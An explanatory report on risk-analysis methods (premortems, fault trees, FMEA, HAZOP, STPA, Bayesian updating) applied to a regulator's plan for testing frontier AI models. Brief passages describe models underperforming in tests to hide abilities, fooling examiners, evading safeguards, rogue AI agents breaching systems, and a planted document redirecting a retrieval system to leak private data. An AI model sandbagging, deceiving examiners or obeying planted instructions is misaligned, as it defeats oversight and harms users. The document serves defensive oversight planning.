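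Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a plan has a 70% chance of success, a premortem that lowers a team's estimate from 70% to 50% makes the estimate less accurate. Neither group of researchers could check whether lower confidence was more accurate, because nobody carried out the plans. In the flu experiment, confidence rose most in the premortem group after students had proposed solutions. That increase would be reasonable if the solutions were good, but a team could also finish a premortem reassured by fixes that don't work.

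The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), found a side effect. Across three experiments and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some imagined doing badly and explained why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

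The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failing were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than people who imagined succeeding were to credit them. Luck does matter in basketball, so some of that blame was fair, but luck also contributes to successful predictions. People in the premortem group were also no more likely to act to improve their results, such as by doing research or changing a prediction. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, whereas in a team, colleagues can object when someone blames outside factors.

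A related finding has failed to replicate. In 2004, Sanna and Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an exam, and about how soon they would finish preparing for it, if they first listed reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and couldn't. This is only indirect evidence against premortems, because the students considered reasons they *might* do poorly, while a premortem treats the failure as certain. The failed replication is still a good reason to be cautious about small studies of confidence.

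### Whether plans turn out better

Few researchers have followed a plan after the premortem to see what happened. *Premortem light* (2016) reports the clearest test, a field experiment with 48 members of a US officer-training programme. Small teams completed six unfamiliar challenges, using a shortened premortem for three and their usual way of checking plans for the other three. With the premortem, teams made better plans, fixated less on one approach and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

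These results are encouraging because each team served as its own comparison. But the teams could see almost immediately whether a plan worked, while a regulator may wait months or years, and its staff may have changed jobs by then.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023) covers a longer project, a year of work by ten teams with 68 members in total. The teams did premortems early on and came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent or reduce the problems. Because all ten teams did a premortem, we can't tell from these results whether it improved their games.

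The experience closest to government planning is also the hardest to evaluate. In an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, practitioners recall using premortems to review US defence strategies and concepts. One of them led a team that did about two dozen reviews between 2002 and 2007 and says it learned something new every time. That is credible, but the practitioners were judging their own work, and any careful review might have taught them something.

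Premortems fairly reliably lower confidence, and they often produce more reasons for failure. One good experiment found that they produce better reasons than brainstorming, and another found better performance on short practical tasks. Nobody has shown that they improve the outcome of a long project or a public policy, or that they make confidence more accurate. A session takes an hour or two, so a regulator doesn't need much evidence to justify trying one, but it would need more to treat a plan as safe because it had been through one.

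### Premortems on forecasts

A premortem on a forecast has to explain two possible errors, because the consensus may prove too high or too low, whereas a plan fails only by not achieving its goal.

Suppose forecasters expect the time horizon of leading AI models to grow 8-fold in the next year. They first imagine that it grew only 3.3-fold, perhaps because a chip shortage held back experiments or reinforcement learning stopped producing large gains. They then imagine that it grew far more than 8-fold, perhaps because AI systems took over more of the research than expected. Either error could also come from the measurement, since METR's estimates can depend heavily on how it counts cheating.

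If the forecasters explained only one of these errors, they would probably move their forecast in that direction, because people tend to find an outcome more likely after they have explained it. This is a particular danger with AI because most recent forecasts of capabilities were too low, so forecasters may be tempted to ask only why the next one might be too low as well. Counting the reasons on each side doesn't solve the problem, since a group may think of ten reasons for faster progress and three for slower progress simply because it has read more about faster progress.

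For yes-or-no questions, a premortem is most useful when the forecast is confident. An event with a 40% chance often happens, and needs no explanation when it does. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were almost sure that AI wouldn't reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A premortem would have made them explain how it could. We don't know whether they would have raised their estimate. Experiments haven't shown that premortems make forecasts more accurate, and Gandhi and colleagues found that people who did one were no more likely to act on it.

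### Asking a language model for a premortem

Analysts can also give the exercise to a language model. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify a forecast's *cruxes* in advance. It defines cruxes as questions that forecasts disagree on and whose answers could have changed the conclusion.

The researchers used 15 questions from Metaculus, including whether the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. An AI system with web search made about 30 forecasts for each question. Another model compared the written forecasts in pairs and listed the cruxes, the factual questions on which they differed. A third model, given only the text of the original question, tried to predict the cruxes.

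One of the 11 different prompts given to the third model was a premortem. It instructed the model to imagine that the consensus forecast had been badly wrong, explain how the forecast could have been too high and how it could have been too low, and then turn those explanations into cruxes.

For each forecasting question, Reber and colleagues took 25 predicted cruxes and 25 actual ones and grouped those about the same thing. On average, 39.9% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 70.9% when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual". The model's predicted cruxes were therefore mostly about different things from those the forecasts disagreed on. For example, one predicted crux was whether Frontier would keep enough cash to avoid bankruptcy, but the forecasts also differed over more specific evidence, such as the restructuring of a rival airline, Spirit.

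These figures combine all 11 prompts, and Reber and colleagues report no separate score for the premortem, so it may have done better or worse than the other ten. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because a second set of predicted cruxes changed it by about ten points. The predicting model couldn't search the web, so it lacked some of the evidence behind the forecasts.

A second test, on 59 college basketball games, removed that last disadvantage by giving the predicting model the same scouting reports as the forecasting model. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds of crux, compared with 39.2% after shuffling, so missing information can't explain the whole problem. This test didn't include a premortem prompt.

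Even a separate score would miss much of a premortem's value. Reber and colleagues measured whether a model could predict where forecasts disagree, but a premortem is most valuable when it exposes a false assumption that all the forecasters share, which would not show up as disagreement. The results do suggest that an analyst who wants to know what a model's forecasts depend on should run the model several times and compare its reasoning, instead of asking it beforehand. A premortem could then look for assumptions that all the forecasts shared.

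### A premortem on the annual-testing plan

The regulator's staff could run a premortem on their plan in an afternoon. Suppose the leader tells them it is November and the plan has failed. In January, the regulator examined every leading developer's models and found nothing dangerous. A newspaper has just revealed that, since March, a company has been using an AI model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The staff each write down reasons for the failure alone, read them out in turn and agree on five. For each reason, they propose a change to the plan and an early sign to watch for.

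| Why the plan failed | Change to the plan | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| The developer improved its model after passing the examination | Developers must report major changes, which trigger a new examination | A developer's models improve sharply soon after an examination |
| The model performed below its real ability during the test | Examiners get more time and access to draw out hidden abilities | A model does much worse on dangerous tasks than on similar harmless ones |
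| The developer submitted the models it sells but kept a stronger one for internal use | Examinations cover internal models | A developer announces results that its public models can't match |
| The company was too small to be on the regulator's list of leading developers | The regulator updates its list every few months | A small company's model nearly matches the leaders on public benchmarks |
| An examiner found a worrying result, but a manager recorded a pass to stay on schedule | Examiners can declare a result inconclusive and extend the test | Every examination finishes on time and none is inconclusive |

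Testing the same models more often would mainly help with the first failure. Even with monthly tests, the regulator could still examine the wrong models, or use a test the right ones can fool.

The fifth reason is the most awkward to raise, since someone in the room would be at fault. The results from Gandhi and colleagues suggest that staff might leave it out and concentrate on what developers did wrong. The leader could ask everyone to include at least one reason that would be the regulator's fault, although nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

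The staff still don't know how likely any of the five failures is, and a vivid one may get more attention than it deserves. Their list also depends on who took part. A former engineer from one of the developers might know of a sixth that nobody at the regulator would think of. Engineers have methods that depend less on who is present, such as fault trees, which work backwards from a failure through the combinations of events that could cause it.

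## Engineering methods for finding failures systematically

Safety engineers can search for failures systematically by working backwards from a bad outcome, forwards from a first mistake, or through a system one part at a time. These methods still require imagination, but they make it harder to overlook a possible failure.

Several of the methods were developed in weapons, spaceflight and nuclear power. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962 to analyse the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and the Reactor Safety Study later used them extensively. Disasters sped up adoption. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment, which combines such methods with estimates of likelihood and severity, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NASA had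 been discouraged from making such calculations when one gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, and it returned to them only after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with one bad outcome, the *top event*. The analyst states it precisely, asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at events that need no further explanation. A *gate* shows how causes combine. An AND gate means all of them have to happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

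For the annual-testing plan, the top event could be that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level at which the regulator has said it will act, and the regulator doesn't know. The tree looks like this:

- The regulator doesn't know that a model has crossed the threshold. This happens if:
  - the model crosses the threshold between examinations (*A*), AND
  - at least one of these is true:
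    - the developer's own tests miss it (*B*), OR
    - the developer notices and doesn't report it (*C*).

Written as logic, the top event *T* is:

*T* = *A* AND (*B* OR *C*) = (*A* AND *B*) OR (*A* AND *C*)

The main output is a list of *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. Here they are {*A*, *B*} and {*A*, *C*}. Each contains two events, but if leading models' time horizons grow 8-fold between examinations, the regulator should expect some model to cross the threshold in that time, so in practice one more failure would cause the top event.

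Suppose the regulator hires an independent group to test every model monthly, and call it *D* if the group misses the capability. Each cut set now has a third event, which makes the system much safer if *D* is independent of the other events. But if the group borrows the developer's tests, one flaw in those tests (*X*) can cause both *B* and *D*. The tree then has a cut set with only two events, {*A*, *X*}, and the extra safeguard doesn't help against it. Engineers call *X* a common cause, and they have to look for common causes before they put probabilities on a tree. Otherwise they will treat the two misses as independent.

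This tree leaves out the case in which the model had already crossed the threshold in January and fooled the examiners. That failure came up in the regulator's premortem, so the analyst should add it as a second branch under an OR gate at the top. A fault tree helps people work out how a known outcome could happen, but they still have to think of the causes themselves.

An event tree runs the other way. It starts with a first event, such as an update that takes a model past the threshold, and asks whether each safeguard works:

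| Do the developer's tests detect the change? | Does the developer report it? | Does the regulator restrict the model in time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Nobody knows about the danger |
| Yes | No | – | Only the developer knows |
| Yes | Yes | No | The regulator knows, but the model stays in use |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The regulator contains the danger |

The three yes-or-no questions produce four paths rather than eight because each question arises only if the previous answer was yes. The third path isn't in the fault tree, since the regulator does know about the model. Better tests wouldn't fix this failure, because the regulator would need the power to act quickly.

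Touzet and colleagues explain that analysts often combine the two methods, using an event tree to show the sequence of events and fault trees to show why each safeguard might fail. A *bow-tie* diagram puts both on one page, with causes to the left of a critical event and consequences to the right. In their example, the critical event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers include limits on the agent's computing power on the left and an internationally coordinated shutdown on the right.

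### Going through a system part by part

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of children's hospital care, sets out the procedure. A team from several professions maps the process, then lists how each step could fail, with causes and effects. It scores each failure for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and combines the scores into a *risk priority number*. The team then proposes corrective actions.

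One step in an improved annual-testing plan might be for developers to report major changes to their models. The report could fail to arrive, arrive after the model is in use, or describe a major change as minor. If it arrives late because company lawyers review every report, an unexamined model is in use for weeks. The regulator could respond by setting a deadline.

Teams usually score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A catastrophic but very rare failure might score 10 × 1 × 6 = 60, and a minor, frequent one 3 × 10 × 2 = 60, so the two get the same priority. Kaplan and Garrick saw this problem in reducing risk to probability times consequence. The scores are also only rankings, so a severity of 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 5.

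Guideword methods give the team a set of words to apply to each step. The best known is the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes as a systematic examination of a planned or existing process. The team states what should happen at a step, then uses each word to suggest how reality could differ. Applied to "the regulator examines each leading developer's models once a year", the words might produce:

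| Guideword | What could happen |
|---|---|
| No | A developer refuses the examination |
| Late | The examination slips until after a new model is in use |
| More | Developers submit so many models that examiners rush |
| Part of | Examiners test the model without the software tools customers connect to it |
| Other than | The developer submits a different version from the one it uses |

For each deviation that seems credible, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The *structured what-if technique* (SWIFT) is a quicker version that uses broader prompts, such as "What if two developers merge?" *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of hospital studies, describes one SWIFT exercise that found 102 risks. The top 20 recommendations seemed to cover about 75% of the estimated risk, which is useful for setting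 priorities, though the estimate excludes any risks the group missed.

Some of the few tests of whether these methods find the right failures come from hospitals, and the results are discouraging. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* checked two teams' analyses of how a hospital used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams identified the main steps of the process, but neither listed omitted doses, the failure staff had reported most often in the hospital trust's incident database. The teams' severity and probability scores were much higher than those from the database and didn't correlate significantly with them.

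Incident databases are incomplete because staff don't report everything, which partly excuses the poor correlation. Missing the most commonly reported failure is harder to excuse, because the teams could have found it by checking the hospital's database before they finished. Different teams may also reach different conclusions. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that researchers have found the reliability of some methods to be low.

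These methods also take time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. Seven of the others failed because the participants had no time.

### Unsafe decisions and missing feedback

A system can fail while every part works as designed. Under the annual-testing plan, everyone could follow the rules and the regulator could still miss a dangerous model. Analysts use *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to look for failures like this by examining who controls what, and what they know when they make decisions.

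Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages, which the regulator could apply to its plan:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* A loss might be a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than most risk analysts do, for a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. Here that could be a model that can break into networks being in use without safeguards.
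2. *Map the control structure.* A diagram shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The regulator can order a developer to restrict a model, and the examination results tell the regulator what the model can do.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each instruction, analysts ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for too long or too short a time.
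4. *Write loss scenarios.* Analysts work out why someone would take each unsafe action, or why a sound instruction might not have its intended effect.

The regulator might never give the instruction to restrict a model, might restrict a model that hospitals use to defend their networks, might act only after an attack, or might lift the restriction before the developer has fixed the problem. It might act late because of a flawed *process model*, STPA's term for a controller's understanding of what it controls. In October, the regulator's understanding still comes from January's test because, as the diagram would show, it receives no information between examinations.

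In STPA, analysts check whether each decision-maker has the information and authority to decide safely. The advantage is that they don't have to start by assuming that something breaks. Unsafe decisions can have technical causes, but they can also come from conflicting goals or a safety team that lacks the authority to stop a project. The analysts then turn the causes into requirements, such as a duty to report changes within a week.

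Mylius found that leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but didn't describe a systematic method for identifying hazards. These companies could use STPA to find where they need capability thresholds, monitoring or emergency procedures. They would then update the process models with the results of model tests.

The evidence that STPA works well for this purpose is thin. Mylius used it to check a published outline of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and found causes of failure that the outline omitted. But the outline wasn't meant to be complete, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The most practical evidence comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability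 of a service. They found defects that, if known in advance, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. However, this was Google's own judgement, and the pilot concerned ordinary service failures.

Critics could also object that STPA is slow, needs specialists and depends on judgement. Mylius replies that a company can start with the worst losses, train its staff and reuse much of the analysis, and that expert judgement may be the best guide available when data are scarce. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) take the effort required more seriously in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They observe that developers of machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA, and propose that language models do part of the work while people check the critical steps.

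### A checklist for general-purpose AI

An engineer can list the pumps and valves in a chemical plant, but a general-purpose AI model doesn't come with a similar list. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a substitute. Analysts work through four categories:

- *Capabilities:* what the system can do, such as planning.
- *Domain knowledge:* what it knows about fields such as cybersecurity, biology or human psychology.
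- *Affordances:* the access, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection.
- *Impact domains:* the people, institutions and parts of nature that it could affect.

The framework divides each category into more specific "aspects" and lists example hazards under each. Analysts add more, using catalogues from other fields. For instance, an analyst who sees phishing in a catalogue of hackers' techniques might add AI-written messages tailored to each victim's psychology.

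In *bottleneck analysis*, analysts hold everything else fixed and ask what would become possible if one aspect reached its highest plausible level. Applied to internet access, this reveals a gap in the annual-testing plan. If a model passes its examination without internet access and the developer connects it to the internet in April, a rule about reporting changes to models wouldn't trigger a new examination, because the model itself hasn't changed. The rule should also cover changes in access.

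Analysts distinguish harms of competence, where a system succeeds at something people don't want, from harms of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Accuracy tests mostly catch incompetence. The two can combine, as when a system plans very well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

Finally, analysts look at how aspects interact. Strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that no two of them would. Twenty aspects form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest checking pairs systematically and finding larger combinations by collecting known threats and imagining new ones.

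For each hazard, analysts trace a path to harm, forwards as in an event tree or backwards as in a fault tree. In one of the framework's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The system later retrieves it while answering a routine question and forwards private data to the attacker. Analysts also consider how harm could spread. If many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic models, the same group of patients could get worse care at all of them.

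Analysts work through these steps in a workbook, where they record their evidence and assumptions and place each scenario in a band for severity and likelihood. The workbook then produces a report card, a count of scenarios in each band and a full log. The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects instead of the average, which could hide a severe scenario among many mild ones.

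Experts in high-risk industries reviewed the framework and particularly liked working both forwards and backwards. But the published workbook was an early version still in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues left it to later studies to measure how many hazards analysts find with it. A thorough assessment takes a lot of expert time, which may be too much for a small regulator or an urgent decision.

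### Prompts from past incidents and AI

Several new tools provide reminders of past incidents, which would have helped the hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a program that writes accident scenarios based on NASA's collection of aviation incident reports. An analyst could ask, for example, how an airliner might be damaged on final approach in clear weather. The program also provides supporting evidence so that experts can review each scenario before anyone relies on it.

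*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that searches 2,034 past incidents for ones that could hold lessons for a new AI product. The tool compares the text of the descriptions and features such as the type of technology, the field of use and the users. For a digital wallet, it suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The two products do different jobs, but both hold sensitive information.

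In 246 comparisons, GPT-4o preferred this tool's suggestions to those of a simple text search 86.2% of the time. The researchers had trained the tool on GPT-4o's ratings, so the result partly shows that the tool learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance.

Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people to write a risk assessment plan, use the tool and revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. But the study had no control group, and people may well prefer a second draft after spending more time on it.

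*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without AI help. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. The AI tool could give hints, refine and group ideas, and find related incidents.

For a chatbot companion, teams with AI help produced 48% more ideas than teams without it, and raters found the ideas more plausible but no more original. They listed 96 risks against 80, a smaller gain. For a system that helps allocate donated kidneys, Govers and colleagues report a 22% gain in ideas, although their published counts of 138 and 98 imply 41%. Teams with AI help listed only 46 risks against 42, and the quality of the ideas improved little. The tool seems to have helped less on the task that required specialist knowledge.

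People's own ideas also focused more on long-term and societal effects, while the AI tool mostly suggested problems with what the model could do. Many participants wanted to write down their own ideas first and use the tool when they got stuck. That seems wise, especially since one participant noticed that people became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short.

Ten workshops is a small sample, and the raters judged whether a risk seemed plausible, not whether it later occurred. A better test would give teams the description of a product from several years ago and compare the risks they list with the product's actual incidents. The researchers would have to make sure that neither the teams nor the AI tool already knew about those incidents.

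### When failures can't be listed

Most of these methods assume that analysts can describe a system's parts or functions and list the ways they might fail, but with AI they often can't. *ARGOS* (2026) describes this problem in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Analysts traditionally start with a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and look up the risks of each. But if users can ask a robot for anything, they create new functions and new risks while using it.

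Wisakanto and colleagues write that engineers can analyse a power grid by studying its generators, lines and transformers, then combining their failure rates, but can't split a neural network into parts in the same way. Developers also keep changing their models, and a capable AI system may find ways around safeguards that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

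Wisakanto and colleagues reply that analysts can sample the possible hazards without listing them all. If analysts examine every category of capability, knowledge, access and impact, they are less likely to spend all their time on a few famous risks. Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim that this finds failures nobody can imagine. *ARGOS* similarly proposes working from combinations of attributes instead of a fixed list of functions.

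Mylius instead suggests analysing the organisation and safeguards around the model. A regulator can describe who tests the model, who sees the results and who can restrict its use, even though nobody can fully describe how the model works inside. A fault tree doesn't require that full description either. It can include the event "the developer's tests miss a dangerous capability" even if nobody knows how the model acquired the capability.

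These replies work well for failures of oversight, such as missing reports or tests that share a flaw. They are much weaker for new kinds of behaviour by the model itself. Sampling may miss such behaviour, and a diagram of the organisation can only show whether someone would notice it and be able to respond. Systematic methods make some gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can see which categories the analysts skipped. But a full workbook can make people too confident. The hospital teams overlooked omitted doses even in a familiar process.

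The regulator should therefore keep Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row even after a thorough search. It also shouldn't treat every event in its fault tree as a real problem. For example, the tree includes a developer that notices a dangerous capability and stays silent, but that doesn't show whether developers behave that way.

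## Turning a feared failure into a testable hypothesis

Premortems and fault trees give analysts a list of ways a plan could fail, but little idea which of them to believe. To find out, analysts can state a feared failure as a specific claim and compare it with rival claims by working out what they would expect to see if each were true. They then look for evidence, especially evidence that they were wrong.

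### From a worry to a claim

"Developers' tests may not be good enough" is too vague to check. It doesn't specify a developer, a test or a capability, so almost any later event would seem to confirm it. The regulator in the annual-testing plan could instead claim that if a model from a particular developer crossed the capability threshold for cyberattacks, the developer's own tests would miss it.

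The claim then needs rivals. The tests might work while the developer keeps the result to itself, or the developer might find the capability and report it promptly. The regulator lists what it would expect to see in each case:

| Observation | The tests would miss it | The developer would hide it | The developer would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports nothing | Likely | Likely | Likely, unless a model has crossed the threshold |
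| Outside examiners find a dangerous capability that the developer's tests missed | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The developer's records contain a dangerous result that it never reported | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| The developer reports a crossed threshold without being asked | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

The regulator will see the first observation for most of the year, but it is almost useless because it fits all three claims. Intelligence analysts call an observation *diagnostic* if it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The other three observations are diagnostic. However, a dishonest developer might keep a bad result out of its records, so inspectors should also talk to the people who ran the tests.

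The regulator should choose its indicators before it looks at the test results. An examiner who suspects a developer and then reads 500 pages of results will find something odd, and may then decide that the hypothesis predicted it. That is harder to do if the examiner has already written down that the only finding that will count is a capability above the threshold that the developer had rated below it.

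An examiner who thinks a company's tests are poor would learn more by looking for dangerous capabilities that the tests caught, since a long list of those would count against the claim. Examiners tend to collect examples of the tests failing instead, but any large company can supply a few of those.

### How far one result should change an estimate

Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer's tests would miss a crossed threshold. It then orders a spot check, in which outside examiners test a model with their own methods and compare their results with the developer's. If the hypothesis is true, the examiners have only a 60% chance of finding a missed capability, because they have time to test only some capabilities. If it is false, they still have a 10% chance of reporting a missed capability, perhaps because they misjudge a borderline result.

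Among 100 developers like this one, 20 would have tests that miss a crossed threshold, and the check would report a missed capability at 12 of them. It would also report one at 8 of the 80 developers with sound tests. Of the 20 positive results, 12 would be correct, so a positive result raises the probability that this developer's tests are poor from 20% to 60%. Of the 80 clean results, 8 would come from developers with poor tests, so a clean result lowers that probability to 10%.

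The same calculation, known as Bayes' rule, is:

*P*(true, given a positive result) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

*P*(true, given a clean result) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

A regulator that treated every positive result as proof would be wrong about two in five of the developers with a positive result. That error rate depends heavily on the probability of a false alarm. If that probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a positive result would raise the estimate only to 33%, and if it were 0.02, to 88%. The regulator could measure the false alarm probability by running the same check on models whose abilities it already knows.

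A second clean result would lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. If the same examiners repeat the same methods, they will probably miss the same things.

Before the check, the regulator expects a positive result 20% of the time and a clean one 80% of the time. Its estimate will be 60% after a positive result and 10% after a clean one, which averages to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, the same as its estimate before the check. An official who expects to be more worried whatever the examiners find is making a common mistake, because they are not treating the check as a test.

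### The Belfer Center's premortem on terrorism

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, in October 2026. The paper collects current evidence about mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments over the life of a model, and examines how those mistakes could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur, and two hypothetical scenarios that illustrate such an attack.

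Predictions about a "major" event are hard to score unless someone defines the word. In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper counted a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. These thresholds come from laws on frontier AI, so they are harder to dismiss as numbers picked to suit an argument. The definition also excludes many incidents. Pazzanese reports that rogue AI agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, but those breaches wouldn't count, however much they cost, because they weren't terrorism.

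"AI-enabled" also needs a definition. An attacker who used a chatbot to translate a leaflet has used AI, but few people would blame the chatbot for the attack. A scorer could count an attack as AI-enabled only if an official investigation finds that the AI system gave the attacker help that would otherwise have been hard to get. Investigators won't always be able to tell, so some attacks might never receive a clear score.

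Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an *open-weight* AI model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly safeguarded *closed-weight* model, which a company runs on its own computers. There is evidence for both possibilities. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on AI safeguards, Casper warned that open-weight models with frontier capabilities were arriving weekly, and that people had deliberately removed the safeguards from about 7,000 models.

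Closed models have done badly too. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. Juelich (2026) recounts in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. Juelich is one of Casper's co-authors, but the government investigators are independent of Casper's group and published their findings a month after the premortem.

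But Casper's prediction, as worded in the interview, is very hard to disprove. Every model is either open-weight or closed-weight, and if terrorists used a closed one, people could say the attack itself proved the safeguards were poor. To make the prediction testable, a scorer would have to define "poorly safeguarded" beforehand, for example as having failed a particular independent test in the previous six months. The prediction would then be wrong if attackers used a closed model that had passed.

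A prediction about how the first attack will happen also can't be scored until there is an attack. Casper hopes the paper will help prevent one, or at least lead to a better-informed discussion afterwards. If it helps ensure that no attack ever happens, the nine predictions can never be tested.

Analysts can still check the steps that are supposed to lead to an attack, because the authors' argument concerns choices that companies and governments are making now. They could follow indicators such as these:

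| Whose choices | Indicator | What would count against the hypothesis that their mistakes will contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Share of leading new models that fail an independent test of their safeguards | The share falls close to zero and stays there as the tests get harder |
| Distributors | Number of models without safeguards on the main download sites | The sites remove them and few reappear |
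| Governments | Time between a powerful model's release and a government assessment of it | Governments regularly finish their assessments before release |

If all three moved in the right direction for a year, the paper's account of how an attack would happen should become less convincing, though none of them would show that an attack was impossible.

### Rival views of AI and terrorism

By contrast, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give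 conventional threats about as much attention as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

These views overlap more than they seem to, because both CSIS and Casper's group could say they had been right if AI improved propaganda for five years and then contributed to a major attack. Analysts can separate the views by adding a number and a date. One claim might be that no AI-enabled attack will pass Casper's thresholds before the end of 2028, and the opposing claim would be that at least one will. A third would be that the first such attack will use conventional weapons.

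The last of these shows why scope matters. Suppose AI helps someone plan a bombing that kills 60 people. This would support the warning in Breaking Defense, but it would not test the Belfer Center's nine predictions, which the Center describes as covering cyber, biological and chemical attacks. That limitation will matter if the predictions seem accurate in a few years.

Terrorists' preference for cheap, reliable tools is a fair argument against expecting exotic plots, but it gets weaker as AI itself becomes cheap and reliable. Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. This suggests that terrorists won't avoid AI just because it is new, though it doesn't show that the group could carry out a biological attack or a large cyber attack.

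### Hypothesis maps and cruxes

Larger fears about AI depend on many claims, and two people can argue for hours before they notice which one they disagree about. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project tried to help by mapping these claims. It expanded a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah made in 2019 with more hypotheses and more recent research.

Each box on the map is a claim or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one box to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals affects how likely they are to try to modify themselves or design their successors. That affects how fast AI could improve, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who rejects the conclusion can point to the box where they disagree.

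The team also planned to fill in the map with experts' probabilities, which users could replace with their own. A computer would then draw values for the boxes thousands of times and count how often each outcome occurred. This would help identify the cruxes. A question is a crux for someone if settling it could move their estimate of catastrophe from 30% to 5%, for example, but is a lower priority if it could only move the estimate to 28%.

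A map like this can look more complete than it is, and its arrows can still be wrong even if every box has a probability. It is probably more useful for finding disagreements than for producing a final number.

Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes behind forecasts of artificial general intelligence: whether current approaches can keep scaling, how quickly AI will spread through society, and how suddenly its capabilities will grow. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions, so more data of the same kind may not settle the argument. Forecasters need to agree in advance which observations would favour one side over another.

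Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

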